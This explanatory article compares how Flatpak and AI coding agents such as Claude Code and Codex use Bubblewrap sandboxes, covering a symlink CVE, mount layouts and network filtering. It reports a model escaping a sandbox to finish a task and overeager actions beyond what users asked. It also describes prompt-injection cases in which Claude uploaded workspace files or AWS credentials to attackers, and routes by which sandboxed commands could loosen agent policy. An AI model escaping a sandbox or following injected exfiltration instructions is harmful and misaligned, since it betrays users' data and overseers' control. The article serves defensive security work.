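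**Network.** With `--unshare-net`, the tests cannot reach the internet, other machines on Ann's network, or servers on her own machine, such as a database that accepts any local connection. Without the option, they have the same network access as Ann.

The network namespace also contains abstract Unix sockets, which have a name but no file. A caller who shares the host's network namespace with the sandbox may therefore expose a service even after leaving its socket file out of the mounts. Access to Unix sockets that have a file depends on the mounts, and these sockets work across network namespaces. Flatpak can therefore give an application a filtered D-Bus connection while denying it all network access.

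### CVE-2026-87766: a symbolic link to the host

During setup, bwrap can reach both the sandbox's files and the host's. An attacker could use this to make bwrap create files outside the sandbox. A researcher with the username geeknik reported the flaw, and McVittie published advisory GHSA-pxhw-h44j-8pfx on 27 August 2026. The flaw received its CVE number later.

The cause was that bwrap, in Larsson's source, put `/newroot/` in front of the destination path and let the kernel look up the result. If part of the path is a symbolic link to an absolute path, the kernel continues the lookup from the current root. During setup, that root is the temporary tree containing both `/newroot` and `/oldroot`, so a link to `/oldroot/home/ann` leads to Ann's real home directory.

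Suppose Ann's command also has the option `--tmpfs /home/ann/project/build/cache`, and a malicious test replaces the project's `build` directory with a link to `/oldroot/home/ann/.config`. The link has no effect during this run, because the finished sandbox has no `/oldroot`. The next time Ann runs the tests, bwrap binds the project and then tries to create `build/cache` inside it, but it follows the link and creates a `cache` directory in her real `~/.config`.

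The example in McVittie's advisory has the link pointing to `/newroot`. This looks like a mistake, because the sentence before it describes a link to `/oldroot`, where the host's files are.

Several things limit the damage. The flaw works only during setup, before the confined program starts, so a running program cannot use it to escape and can only leave a link for the next start. Bwrap creates the files as the user who ran it, who is usually not root. The attacker normally does not control bwrap's arguments, so they can choose the directory but not the file's name or contents.

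The severity depends on the caller. An empty directory in the wrong place does little harm, but the `--file` option writes data, and in Larsson's source it first empties any existing file with that name. The risk is greatest when a caller creates files with predictable names inside a directory that the confined program controls. According to the advisory, Flatpak was affected if an application was malicious or compromised. Red Hat's *Bug 2530542 (CVE-2026-87766)* (2026) rates the flaw as high severity.

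Version 0.12.0 looks up these paths with `openat2`, a newer system call, and its flag `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT`. The flag makes the kernel treat a chosen directory as the root for the whole lookup, even when it encounters an absolute link or a `..`. With `/newroot` as that directory, the malicious link leads to `/newroot/oldroot/home/ann/.config`, which is inside the sandbox and normally does not exist. This also helps harmless software, since some system images contain absolute links for ordinary reasons. Bubblewrap's release notes describe the change as a correction to how bwrap resolves these links.

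On kernels without `openat2`, bwrap uses its own code to imitate the system call. Packagers can leave this code out by setting a new build option, `assume_kernel`, to Linux 5.6 or later. McVittie did so for Debian because he considered `openat2` the safest method available, so Debian's package no longer runs on kernels older than the one in Debian 11.

Debian's *CVE-2026-87766* lists Debian 12, which has Bubblewrap 0.8.0, as still vulnerable. Red Hat released fixes for Enterprise Linux 8, 9 and 10 on 19 October 2026. Debian's development branch has since moved to version 0.13.0.

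### `--not-a-security-boundary`: when a remount fails

Version 0.12.0 also added this option for callers such as Steam, which don't rely on bwrap for protection. Antonio Ospite proposed it in Bubblewrap's pull request 751 because of automounts, which are directories where the system mounts a disk only when a program first opens them. If the disk is missing, bwrap may get the error "No such device" when it tries to remount the directory with the restrictions it needs. It normally stops at this error, but with the option it prints a warning and continues.

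McVittie, who reviewed the change, expected it to leave the failed directory without the restrictions, and asked Ospite to check. Ospite set up two automounts, one at `/mnt/good` for a working disk and one at `/mnt/bad` for a disk that did not exist. He then passed `--ro-bind /mnt /mnt` together with the new option. The working disk was read-only in the sandbox, but `/mnt/bad` was still marked as writable. In a second test with an ordinary `--bind`, `/mnt/bad` also lacked the settings that make the kernel ignore setuid permissions and device files.

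The test exposed no data because there was nothing to write to at `/mnt/bad`, but in another case the directory might hold files the caller wanted to protect.

Ospite also found that the error occurred only when another program was trying to open the missing disk at the same moment. Otherwise, the remount succeeded even without the new option. A caller who adds the option to avoid an occasional startup error therefore gets a sandbox that is usually as strict as before but sometimes less strict.

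## How do coding agents use bubblewrap to run shell commands?

A coding agent does much of its work through shell commands. The model generates a command, the agent program runs it on the user's machine, and the output goes back to the model. Without a sandbox, the command can do anything the user can. On Linux, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI can run these commands under bwrap. The agent program calls bwrap and writes its command line, as Flatpak does for desktop applications. Unlike Flatpak, it has no packager's list of permissions, because the model generates the commands as it works.

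### Fewer permission prompts

Claude Code at first let the model read files freely but asked the user to approve writes, shell commands and network access. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved about 93% of these prompts and gave each one less attention as they saw more of them. With a sandbox, the agent can ask less often because the kernel limits what a command can do even if nobody has checked it.

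Anthropic introduced the sandbox in October 2025. Its *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% "in our internal usage", but does not give the number of users, the period or the method of comparison. Anthropic's later post repeats the figure without mentioning internal usage, and InfoQ (2026) attributes the figure to the company.

The 84% therefore comes from a company counting interruptions among its own staff. It probably includes people on macOS, where Claude Code uses the built-in Seatbelt sandbox instead of bwrap. Some drop was also certain, since Claude Code can skip the prompt for a sandboxed command. Most of the commands people used to approve can apparently run inside the sandbox, but the 84% doesn't measure how often the sandbox stopped a harmful one.

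### What Claude Code puts inside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic, and the user turns it on with `/sandbox` or in a settings file. Claude Code then wraps each shell command separately, along with any processes it starts. It builds the sandbox with sandbox-runtime, an open-source package that calls bwrap on Linux.

Much of Claude Code runs outside the bubblewrap sandbox. Its built-in tools for reading and editing files follow Claude Code's own permission rules. Hooks (commands the user has configured to run at certain moments) and local MCP servers (programs that give the model extra tools) run with the user's full access. If a user blocks a directory only for sandboxed commands, the built-in file reader can still open it.

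Claude Code's per-command sandbox covers only shell commands, so Anthropic considers it insufficient for fully unattended work. To confine the whole Claude Code process, a user can start it through sandbox-runtime's own command, `srt`. This takes more setup, because the agent cannot work unless the user lets it write to the project and to Claude Code's own configuration, and connect to Anthropic's servers.

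By default, a command in the per-command sandbox can read almost the whole machine, including files that hold credentials. It can write to the working directory, a temporary directory, and any directories the user has added. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to hide, so users have to name them. They can block a file outright or, on Linux, have Claude Code show the command a copy with a placeholder in place of the secret. The network proxy then puts the real value into requests to approved hosts. This requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic, which is still an experimental feature.

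Some paths inside the working directory stay read-only, including `.git/hooks`, `.bashrc`, the settings of some code editors, and Claude Code's own configuration. Git runs the scripts in `.git/hooks` at events such as a commit, so if a sandboxed test could write a script there, it would run with the user's full access at the next commit outside the sandbox.

Bwrap cannot mount anything over a file that does not exist, so Claude Code creates an empty read-only placeholder for each protected file that is missing and deletes the placeholder when the command ends. If something kills the session first, the placeholder remains, and later attempts to save a setting at that path fail.

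The same difficulty leaves a gap when the whole session runs under `srt`. The runtime builds its list of protected paths once, at launch, so if the agent later runs `git init` in a subdirectory, the new repository's hooks are writable. macOS checks each write as it happens, so new repositories get the same protection as old ones.

Claude Code runs each command in its own network namespace with no outside connection. A relay program, `socat`, passes the command's traffic to a proxy on the host, which checks hostnames against a list that starts empty. Because each command has its own loopback device, a test cannot connect to a development server that an earlier command started.

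The last part is an optional seccomp filter. A read-only mount does not stop a program from connecting to a socket file, so a command that can see the host's whole tree could contact Docker or an SSH agent. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)* describes a filter on the system call that creates Unix sockets. Seccomp can filter this call because it gives the kind of socket as a plain number. If the filter is missing, the user has to install it separately. Anthropic notes that without the filter, a sandboxed command on WSL2, the Linux environment inside Windows, can start Windows programs. This is possible because WSL2 starts them by sending a request through a Unix socket.

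### Codex moves from Landlock to bubblewrap

Until March 2026, Codex confined commands differently. Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025) described a Linux sandbox that controlled file access with Landlock and blocked the network with a seccomp filter. Landlock lets a process restrict its own access to files without making new mounts. The confined program still sees the host's directory tree, but the kernel blocks any file access the rules do not allow.

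Landlock works on machines where bwrap cannot start, but a Landlock rule grants access to a directory and everything below it. That makes it awkward to let a command write to a project while keeping its `.git` directory read-only. With bwrap, the caller can bind-mount the project as writable and then bind-mount `.git` over it as read-only.

On 4 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) added bwrap support to Codex behind a setting that was off by default. Its stated reasons were explicit writable directories, the option to make some directories read-only, and finer control of the network. On 11 March the developers made bubblewrap the default, as OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026) records, and the change reached users in version 0.115.0. Users can still choose Landlock as an override, but Codex accepts it only if the older model can express their file policy exactly.

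### How Codex arranges the files

Codex turns its sandbox on automatically in the default permissions mode. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the sandbox covers the commands Codex starts, such as `git`, package managers and test runners. In `workspace-write` mode, those commands can read files and write to the project.

According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex starts with `--ro-bind / /`, the same option as in Larsson's first example from 2016, which makes the whole host filesystem visible but read-only. It then adds a `--bind` for each writable directory and another `--ro-bind` for the protected paths inside it, including `.git` and `.codex`, Codex's own configuration directory.

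Users can nest these rules, for example by making `/repo` writable, hiding `/repo/a`, and making `/repo/a/b` writable again. Because bwrap applies mounts in order, Codex sorts the rules to mount each directory before anything inside it. If a protected path doesn't exist or passes through a symbolic link, Codex mounts `/dev/null` at the missing or linked part, so the command can't put its own directory there.

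Codex protects all of `.git` from writes, whereas Claude Code protects only the hooks and the configuration file. A sandboxed command in Claude Code can therefore run `git commit`, which has to write to `.git`. In Codex, `git commit` should fail unless the user approves running it outside the sandbox.

Codex always creates its own user and PID namespaces. It requests the user namespace explicitly because bwrap does not create one automatically when run as root. OpenAI found that Codex failed in containers where it ran as root without CAP_SYS_ADMIN, because bwrap tried to create the other namespaces without first creating a user namespace and the kernel blocked this.

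If the user restricts the network, Codex adds `--unshare-net`, and in managed proxy mode a small bridge inside the sandbox carries traffic to approved proxies on the host.

Codex has bwrap start Codex's own helper program inside the sandbox, and the helper installs the seccomp filter before it runs the user's command. In proxy mode, the bridge needs a Unix socket, which the filter doesn't let the command use. If Codex passed the filter to bwrap with `--seccomp`, the filter would take effect before the bridge could start.

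### Why Codex prefers the distribution's copy

In version 0.115.0, Codex ran only a bubblewrap compiled into its own executable, so users did not have to install anything. Within a week, users reported that sandboxed commands failed on some Ubuntu machines. The errors occurred early in bwrap's setup, when it writes the table of user IDs and starts the loopback device. On the same machines, `/usr/bin/bwrap` worked, but a copy of it elsewhere failed.

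The cause was Ubuntu's AppArmor restriction on user namespaces. Ubuntu's profile for bubblewrap exempts only `/usr/bin/bwrap`, and Codex's bundled copy had a different path. On 17 March OpenAI changed Codex to run `/usr/bin/bwrap` if it exists and the bundled copy otherwise.

This led to a second problem, because some distributions ship a bwrap older than version 0.9.0, which lacks the `--argv0` option for setting the name a program starts under. Codex is one executable that acts as several tools and chooses its role by that name, so it used the option to start its helper inside the sandbox. The developers first made Codex use the bundled copy of bwrap on such systems. OpenAI also considered going back to Landlock, which would have avoided the problem, but judged that this would weaken the default sandbox and break the proxy mode.

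By April 2026 Codex had gone back to using the system's bwrap, even an old version, and started the helper differently. It now uses the first `bwrap` on the user's search path that is outside the current working directory. This presumably keeps a malicious project from supplying a fake `bwrap`.

As a result, Codex's sandbox gets security fixes when the distribution ships them. Debian 13 users, for example, get the fix for the symbolic-link flaw through normal package updates, without a new Codex release, while Debian 12 users still lack it.

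### When the sandbox cannot start

The two agents behave differently on a machine that lacks something the sandbox needs.

| Problem | Claude Code, sandbox turned on | Codex, default mode |
|---|---|---|
| No bwrap on the machine | Runs commands without a sandbox | Warns at startup and uses its bundled copy |
| Kernel or AppArmor refuses a user namespace | Command probably fails | Warns at startup; sandboxed commands fail |
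| Container forbids a new `/proc` | Command fails, unless the user has chosen to reuse the container's `/proc` | Can leave out the new `/proc` |
| WSL1, which has no user namespaces | Runs commands without a sandbox | Rejects commands that need the sandbox |

Claude Code's entry for user namespaces is an inference from the two reasons Anthropic lists for running commands without a sandbox: a missing dependency and an unsupported platform. A blocked user namespace is neither, so bwrap most likely starts and fails, and the command fails too. For Ubuntu 24.04, Anthropic and OpenAI both tell users to load an AppArmor profile for bwrap. As a last resort, OpenAI also gives a command to turn off Ubuntu's restriction on user namespaces for every program.

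The first row matters most. Someone who turns on Claude Code's sandbox and copies the settings to a machine without bwrap may end up running commands there without a sandbox. Glycin also handled images without a sandbox on flooklab's hardened machine. A user or an administrator can set `failIfUnavailable`, which makes Claude Code exit at startup instead. Codex has the safer default, although its bundled copy of bwrap also needs user namespaces and does not work where the kernel forbids them.

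If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox using the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter. In manual mode, the user sees a prompt marked "unsandboxed". In auto mode, a second model reviews the command, and in the mode that bypasses permissions, the command runs without review. An existing rule that allows every `curl` command, for example, also approves unsandboxed retries of `curl` commands. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false disables unsandboxed retries.

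Codex has its own approval step for anything beyond the sandbox boundary. Requests normally go to the user, who can have a reviewing agent decide some of them. Users can also write rules that let commands with a given prefix run outside the sandbox.

### Other agents

Some smaller agents and toolkits also use bwrap, with different policies. The *agent-code-lib 0.16.1* library gives commands read-only access to the whole host filesystem but leaves the network open unless the user asks for it to be closed. According to a comment in its source, most of a coding agent's commands need outbound connections for git and package managers.

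The layout in Reloaded Project's *Extra Sandboxing Notes* is closer to Flatpak's. The sandbox contains selected system directories, a writable workspace and an artificial home directory at `/home/sandbox`, and it has no network access. The user's real home directory isn't there, so commands cannot read keys from it or use compilers and package managers installed in it.

Other developers reuse Anthropic's and OpenAI's sandbox code. *sandbox-runtime* (Mill, 2026) mentions an extension that brings Anthropic's package to pi, another coding agent. The package *zerobox-linux-sandbox 0.2.4* is a fork of Codex's sandbox and keeps its read-only root and protected `.git`. Any weakness in the original layouts may therefore also affect other developers' agents.

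### Running a project's tests

Suppose Ann's agent needs to run a Python project's tests. The command below combines choices from the agents above, but none of them uses this exact command.

```
bwrap --ro-bind / / \
      --dev /dev \
      --proc /proc \
      --tmpfs /tmp \
      --tmpfs /home/ann/.ssh \
      --bind /home/ann/project /home/ann/project \
      --ro-bind /home/ann/project/.git /home/ann/project/.git \
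      --unshare-user --unshare-pid --unshare-ipc --unshare-net \
      --unsetenv GITHUB_TOKEN \
      --new-session \
      --die-with-parent \
      --seccomp 9 \
      --chdir /home/ann/project \
      -- pytest
```

| Option | Why the agent passes it |
|---|---|
| `--ro-bind / /` | The tests find Python and every library at its usual path but cannot change them. |
| `--dev /dev` | It replaces the host's devices with the few harmless ones that programs expect. |
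| `--proc /proc` | Together with `--unshare-pid`, it hides Ann's other processes. |
| `--tmpfs /tmp` | The tests get an empty temporary directory, and the host's `/tmp`, which may contain sockets, disappears. |
| `--tmpfs /home/ann/.ssh` | An empty directory covers Ann's SSH keys. |
| `--bind` for the project | `pytest` can write its cache and reports. |
| `--ro-bind` for `.git` | The tests cannot plant a hook that would run at Ann's next commit. |
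| `--unshare-user` | Bwrap would do this for Ann anyway. The explicit option matters if the agent runs as root in a container. |
| `--unshare-ipc` | The tests cannot attach to shared memory that belongs to Ann's other programs. |
| `--unshare-net` | The tests cannot send data to the internet or reach servers on Ann's machine over the network. |
| `--unsetenv GITHUB_TOKEN` | It removes an access token that the tests would otherwise inherit. |
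| `--new-session` | The tests cannot type commands into Ann's terminal through TIOCSTI. |
| `--die-with-parent` | If the agent crashes, the kernel ends the tests too. |
| `--seccomp 9` | The agent has opened a compiled filter as file number 9. This one refuses new Unix sockets, so the tests cannot contact services on the host whose socket files they can see. |
| `--chdir` | The tests start in the project directory. |
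| `--` | Bwrap treats everything after it as the command, even a name that looks like an option. |

Because bwrap applies mounts in order, `--ro-bind / /` has to come first. The command also works only if `/home/ann/.ssh` and `.git` exist. If Ann has no `.ssh` directory, bwrap tries to create one, fails because `/home/ann` is already read-only, and exits before running any test. An agent has to check that such paths exist each time it builds the command.

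The tests can still read Ann's other files, including any cloud credentials under `~/.aws`. They cannot send these files anywhere directly, but they can print the contents, and the agent passes a command's output to the model.

Some ordinary test suites fail under these options, such as those that need a PostgreSQL database already running on Ann's machine. Claude Code users have the same problem, and Anthropic suggests listing the test script among the commands that run outside the sandbox. The script then has Ann's full access. Because the model can edit any script in the working directory, Anthropic also recommends that users make Claude Code ask before each run, and that they read the script when prompted.

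## Which Flatpak assumptions hold for an AI agent's shell commands?

Flatpak and the coding agents run the same Bubblewrap executable, so any difference in protection comes from the callers and the programs they run in it. Flatpak's design rests on at least seven assumptions about the confined program and its surroundings. Its developers did not publish these as a list, so they are inferred here from how Flatpak starts an application.

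The threats also differ. Flatpak protects the user from an application whose publisher may be malicious or whose code may have a flaw. For agents, Anthropic distinguishes misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside. Outside attacks include prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in text it reads, such as a project's README. The model can also misbehave without an attacker, and Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task.

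### The caller and its policy are outside the sandbox

Flatpak reads an application's permissions from metadata that the application cannot edit. An agent program also runs outside the sandbox it builds, but some of its settings may be inside. Claude Code reads settings from a `.claude` directory in the project, and Codex reads some from `.codex`. Confined commands need to write to the project too. If a command could edit those settings files, it could loosen the policy for the next command or add a hook that the agent program runs with the user's full access. The assumption that a confined program cannot edit its own permissions therefore holds only partly for agents, because it depends on the agent's developers finding and protecting every such file.

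Anthropic's list of protected paths has grown to include Claude Code's settings, skills and hooks in the directories above the project, and most of `~/.claude`. It also covers files that would turn the project into a bare Git repository, which keeps its configuration and hooks at the top level instead of in `.git`. On Linux, Claude Code deletes a top-level `HEAD` file that appears while a sandboxed command is running. Users cannot exempt any of these paths without turning off filesystem isolation altogether, and a project's own settings cannot do that.

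OpenAI's developers protected `.codex` before they let repositories carry Codex settings. According to their commit message, *feat: if .codex is a sub-folder of a writable root*, the protection at first worked only on macOS, and they planned to extend it to other systems. Codex's Linux sandbox now has it too.

Read-only mounts do not help if the harmful settings were already in the repository when the user cloned it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the most direct case, a cloned repository contained a settings file that defined a hook, and Claude Code ran the hook at startup, before it asked about trust. Anthropic fixed this by having Claude Code read project settings only after the user accepts. The sandbox could not have stopped the hook, because hooks run outside it.

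After the user accepts, a repository's settings can still loosen some restrictions, for example by listing commands to run unsandboxed. Since version 2.1.285, Claude Code ignores these entries if an administrator has required the sandbox. Before that version, a project could also re-enable unsandboxed retries for a user who had disabled them.

An agent's caller also differs from Flatpak's because it can receive requests from the model to run commands outside the sandbox. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can lead Claude Code's outer process to do so. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, so no outer process could grant an exception. Anthropic later moved the part that communicates with the model out of the virtual machine, because a failure at startup had left users with an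 agent that could not respond, but the model's commands still run inside it.

Callers can also have ordinary bugs. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes one in the package that builds Claude Code's sandbox. When a policy allowed no domains, the runtime did not enforce the network restriction properly, so allowing no domains could give a user less protection than allowing one. Version 0.0.16 fixed the bug.

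### The sandbox starts empty and gains a fixed runtime

By default, a Flatpak application sees no host files except its runtime, its own files and two private directories, according to Flatpak's *Sandbox Permissions*. Flatpak also exposes a few harmless items, such as fonts and icons, under `/run/host`, according to GNOME's *Flatpak in detail, part 3*. The packager chose the runtime and knows what the application needs from it.

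Flatpak's assumption that an app can run without access to most of the host's files does not hold for Claude Code and Codex, which by default let commands read almost the whole host. They do so because a developer's compilers, language versions and package caches may be anywhere, often in the home directory, and the agent's developers cannot predict which ones a project uses. As a result, commands can also read the user's keys and tokens.

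The network restriction has to make up for this. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both kinds of isolation, since without network isolation a compromised agent could send out SSH keys. But most users have to allow some hosts, and an allowed host can also receive stolen data.

Claude Cowork's network filter had to permit connections to Anthropic's own servers. An outside researcher placed a file containing hidden instructions and an attacker's API key in the user's workspace. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Anthropic added a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, and now advises developers to assume that allowing a domain allows everything its servers can do.

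In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step was to read the employee's AWS credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The result comes from a single prompt, and Anthropic does not say whether the sandbox was on. Because the instructions came from the user, there was little to mark them as malicious. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking the connection and keeping the credentials out of reach.

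One of the two remedies that agent developers offer is to hide chosen paths. Claude Code users can list credential files one by one, or use a setting called `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` to hide the home directory and other places that hold user files. Apache Magpie has an automatic test that fails if the project's sandbox settings no longer hide the home directory or if they re-allow a credential path such as `~/.ssh`.

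Bwrap can only mount over particular paths, so enforcing a rule such as "hide every `.env` file" requires finding the matching files first. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex on Linux does this search before the sandbox starts, and users may have to limit how many directory levels it covers. Matching files below that limit, or created after the search, would presumably stay readable.

The other remedy is to start from an empty tree, as Flatpak does. *feat(linux-sandbox): support restricted ReadOnlyAccess in bwrap*, by the OpenAI developer viyatb-oai, added a mode in which Codex begins with `--tmpfs /` and adds read-only binds for common system paths such as `/usr` and `/etc`. Before that change, Codex refused to run under a policy that restricted read access. The new layout resembles Flatpak's, except that the programs and libraries come from the host.

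Users may not get the file restrictions they expect. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* warns that, as of April 2026, Codex could read almost anything on the computer, however it was configured. OpenAI has since documented permission profiles that deny reads, but still labels them beta. OpenAI also warns that Codex ignores a profile if any loaded configuration file contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting.

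### The user grants files one by one

Flatpak can give an application access to individual documents. *overview of flatpaks permission models* (TheEvilSkeleton, 2023) gives the example of Upscaler, an image tool. When the user drops a picture on its window, Upscaler receives a path to that file in a private location under `/run/user/1000/doc`, but gets no access to the rest of the Pictures directory. GNOME's *Flatpak* (2018) describes the service behind this, which records the files each application may see and lets the user revoke that access.

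Flatpak's packagers do not always use this service, because they can request access to the whole home directory instead. The assumption already fails for applications with that permission. In the forum thread *Why is full $HOME access default?*, one user argues that "sandbox" is a misnomer for these applications, and another replies that many applications do not work without the permission. The thread's title is slightly wrong, since Flatpak grants this access only if the packager requests it.

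This assumption fails differently for agents. The user gives the agent write access to a whole project while working in it too. A project contains many files that other programs later run or take settings from, such as build scripts, test configuration, package-manager hooks and editor tasks. Suppose a sandboxed command adds a line to one of Ann's build scripts. Inside the sandbox the line can do little, because it has no network access and cannot write outside the project. When Ann later runs `make` in her own terminal, the line runs with all her permissions. It may also run on a colleague's machine or a build server. Bwrap has still worked correctly, because it restricts the sandboxed processes but not programs that later use the files those processes changed.

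OpenAI warns users to be careful about letting commands change build steps, scripts, package-manager hooks, shell startup files, or shared directories, since other people or tools may later run their contents without a sandbox.

The read-only mounts over `.git/hooks`, `.vscode` and similar paths remove part of the risk by protecting files that a program executes without the user asking for them by name. But according to Anthropic, `git merge` and `git checkout` fail in the sandbox if they need to replace a protected file. The sandbox cannot protect the `Makefile` or the tests this way, because editing those files is often the agent's task.

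For the rest, the user has to review the changes. After unattended runs, Anthropic recommends reviewing every path the user left writable and, on Linux, also anything the session created. `git diff` is not enough because it leaves out files that Git ignores. These usually include installed dependencies and build output, which the next build may execute.

When Codex starts, it recommends write access for folders under version control and read-only mode for others, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI gives no reason there, but a likely one is that users can inspect and undo changes under version control.

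A similar problem arises within a single session if the user has told Claude Code to run certain commands outside the sandbox. Anthropic's example is `docker compose`, which acts on a file in the project. Claude can write that file and then run the command with the user's full access. A narrower rule for which commands run outside the sandbox reduces the risk. Keeping the script or configuration file outside the writable directories would stop sandboxed commands from changing it, but Claude's own editing tools follow separate rules.

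Agents also read some project files as instructions. Anthropic expects attackers to plant text in files such as `CLAUDE.md`, which Claude Code loads at the start of each session, so that one successful injection also affects later sessions. It suggests using classifiers to check this text at startup.

A container or virtual machine does not solve this problem if it mounts the real project with write access, because Ann will still run the changed files on her own machine. She could run her own builds and tests in a sandbox too, which would confine the changed script. That is an inference from how bwrap works, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI presents it as the standard remedy.

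### Setup happens once, over installed files

When a user opens a Flatpak application, bwrap sets up the sandbox once, mostly from a runtime and an application that code inside the sandbox can't change. An agent calls bwrap for each shell command, so setup happens every time, and from the second command on, the project may contain files that earlier commands wrote.

Before version 0.12.0, the symbolic-link flaw CVE-2026-87766 meant that a link left by one command could make bwrap create files outside the sandbox when it prepared the sandbox for the next command. Agents were probably exposed to this flaw more often than Flatpak was, because they mount protected paths and placeholders inside the project, where confined commands control the surrounding directories. This is an inference from the agents' layouts. McVittie's advisory names Flatpak and "other app frameworks that work in a similar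 way", but it does not mention coding agents.

Such placeholders are empty files, so they would probably have done little damage. Version 0.12.0 removes this particular danger when an agent builds its next sandbox over a project that a hostile command has rearranged. Users have to make sure they have the fix, because both agents normally run the distribution's bwrap, and Debian 12's version is still vulnerable.

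The fix does not cover decisions that the agent program makes before it calls bwrap. The program checks which protected paths exist and whether any of them are links, then writes the command line. If another process, such as a server that an earlier command left running, changes the project between the check and the mount, the command line no longer matches the files. Flatpak had a related problem in 2024 and fixed it with `--bind-fd`. An agent could use the same option to hold a directory open from the check until the mount.

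Anthropic learned a similar lesson with Claude Cowork, where a link inside a permitted folder could point outside it. It advises resolving links before checking the resulting path. In Claude Code, if a link appears where a protected settings file should be, the sandbox also protects the link's target, starting with the next command.

As that last rule shows, rebuilding the sandbox for each command has the advantage of letting the caller respond to changes. A user can also edit the list of readable paths during a session, and the edit applies to the next command. The standalone runtime lacks this advantage because it fixes its list of protected paths at launch.

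This assumption fails, so an agent's developers have to expect that an attacker may have arranged the files used in every setup phase. Some of the agents' rules are already written this way.

### Permissions are declared in advance

A Flatpak packager lists an application's permissions in the `finish-args` section of its manifest. The example in Purism's *Application Permissions* requests access to the display and read-only access to one settings directory. Anyone can read the list before installing the application, and the application's needs change only when its developers release a new version.

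Flatpak's assumption that a developer can list an app's permissions in advance does not hold for an agent's shell commands, because they depend on the task and on the output of earlier commands. Agent developers replace the manifest with a default policy and a way to request more permissions.

The code editor Zed, which includes an agent, prompts the user when a tool needs more access than its default sandbox allows. The request can be for particular hosts, particular writable paths, or permission to run a command without a sandbox. The user can grant it for one action, for the current conversation, or permanently. Zed saves permanent grants in its settings file, which over time becomes a kind of manifest. The user approves these entries in the middle of other work, whereas a packager can consider the whole list at once.

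Claude Code's auto mode has something closer to a declaration for each command. According to Anthropic, Claude lists the hosts a command needs before it runs, and a second model reviews the list together with the command. If the second model approves, those hosts are open to that command only, for as long as it runs. A connection to any other host fails, and Claude can then run the command again with the missing host added to the list. Because the same model writes both the command and its list of permissions, the protection depends on the reviewer.

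OpenAI also offers a reviewer for requests that go beyond Codex's sandbox. According to OpenAI, the reviewer looks for data theft, attempts to find credentials, lasting changes that weaken security, and destructive actions. If it crashes or gives an answer that Codex cannot parse, Codex does not run the action.

These reviewers make mistakes. Anthropic reports that auto mode misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, those that go beyond what the user asked for. Human reviewers may do no better, given how readily Claude Code users approved prompts. However, their approval rate does not show how many approvals were wrong, because most commands are harmless.

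Flatpak also has prompts at run time, but the way each works suggests that Flatpak's prompts and an agent's require different judgments from the user. In Flatpak's file chooser, picking a file grants access to it, so the user can see exactly which file the grant covers. An agent's prompt often shows a shell command, and the user has to predict what the command will do. A prompt for access to one host or one directory is closer to Flatpak's, because the sandbox still limits the command afterwards.

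### The sandbox can forbid further sandboxes

Flatpak's developers block user namespaces inside an application's sandbox and offer a portal for applications that need a second sandbox. This restriction causes problems for some software. In Mozilla's bug tracker, developers discuss how Firefox loses its own namespace isolation inside Flatpak but keeps its seccomp filter. One participant objects to the claim that this disables most of Firefox's internal sandbox. In *Help with running bubblewrap in a Flatpak*, a packager's command-line tool uses bwrap to keep game modifications away from the home directory, but cannot start it inside Flatpak. Another user suggests the portal.

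Developers' tools are more likely than typical desktop applications to need to create a sandbox inside the one they run in. A project's tests may start a browser that builds its own sandbox, or the project may itself be a sandboxing tool. If an agent program passed `--disable-userns`, as Flatpak does, those tests would have to turn off the inner sandbox or run outside the agent's. Neither agent's documentation describes a counterpart to Flatpak's portal, which lets an application request a second, tighter sandbox.

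Flatpak banned nested user namespaces for two reasons. One was that an application could forge the file that portals use to identify it. This mostly doesn't apply to Claude Code and Codex, which do not grant rights by means of such a file. The other was that user namespaces expose more of the kernel, which is at least as true for an agent. In the Fedora forum thread *Are nested namespaces a security concern?*, one participant calls nested namespaces mostly safe today and says that Flatpak's developers are apparently considering lifting the restriction. Another replies that nested namespaces remain a risk.

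Running an agent's sandbox inside a container causes problems too. An ordinary container usually refuses to let bwrap mount a new `/proc`, and Anthropic advises reusing the container's existing `/proc` only if the container already provides the isolation users need. If a container blocks bwrap, OpenAI tells users to rely on the container for protection and run Codex without its own sandbox. It recommends this only for trusted repositories and warns that a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

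Some common tools do not work in the sandbox for other reasons. Anthropic lists `docker` as incompatible and tells users to run any Docker commands they need outside the sandbox. Commands run this way have the user's full access, so a stricter sandbox can lead users to run more commands with that access. This assumption holds only for projects whose tools need no sandbox of their own.

### The kernel is shared and trusted

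Bwrap relies on the kernel to enforce every restriction, and the host and all its sandboxes share one kernel. A flaw that lets an ordinary process take over the kernel defeats both Flatpak's sandbox and an agent's. The assumption that the kernel will enforce the restrictions therefore holds for agents as it does for Flatpak, though it may be somewhat weaker for them.

There are two reasons to think so, both inferences. First, a Flatpak application is a fixed program that its publisher released and many people run, whereas an agent's sandbox runs whatever the model writes or downloads, including code it compiles on the spot. Second, Flatpak's filter blocks a range of system calls, including the one for tracing other processes. The optional filter that Anthropic documents for Claude Code is meant only to block Unix sockets, so it leaves more of the kernel exposed.

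An agent program could pass a stricter filter through `--seccomp`, but debuggers and browsers use some of the system calls that Flatpak blocks. Debian describes turning off unprivileged user namespaces as a hardening measure, but doing so stops bwrap from working.

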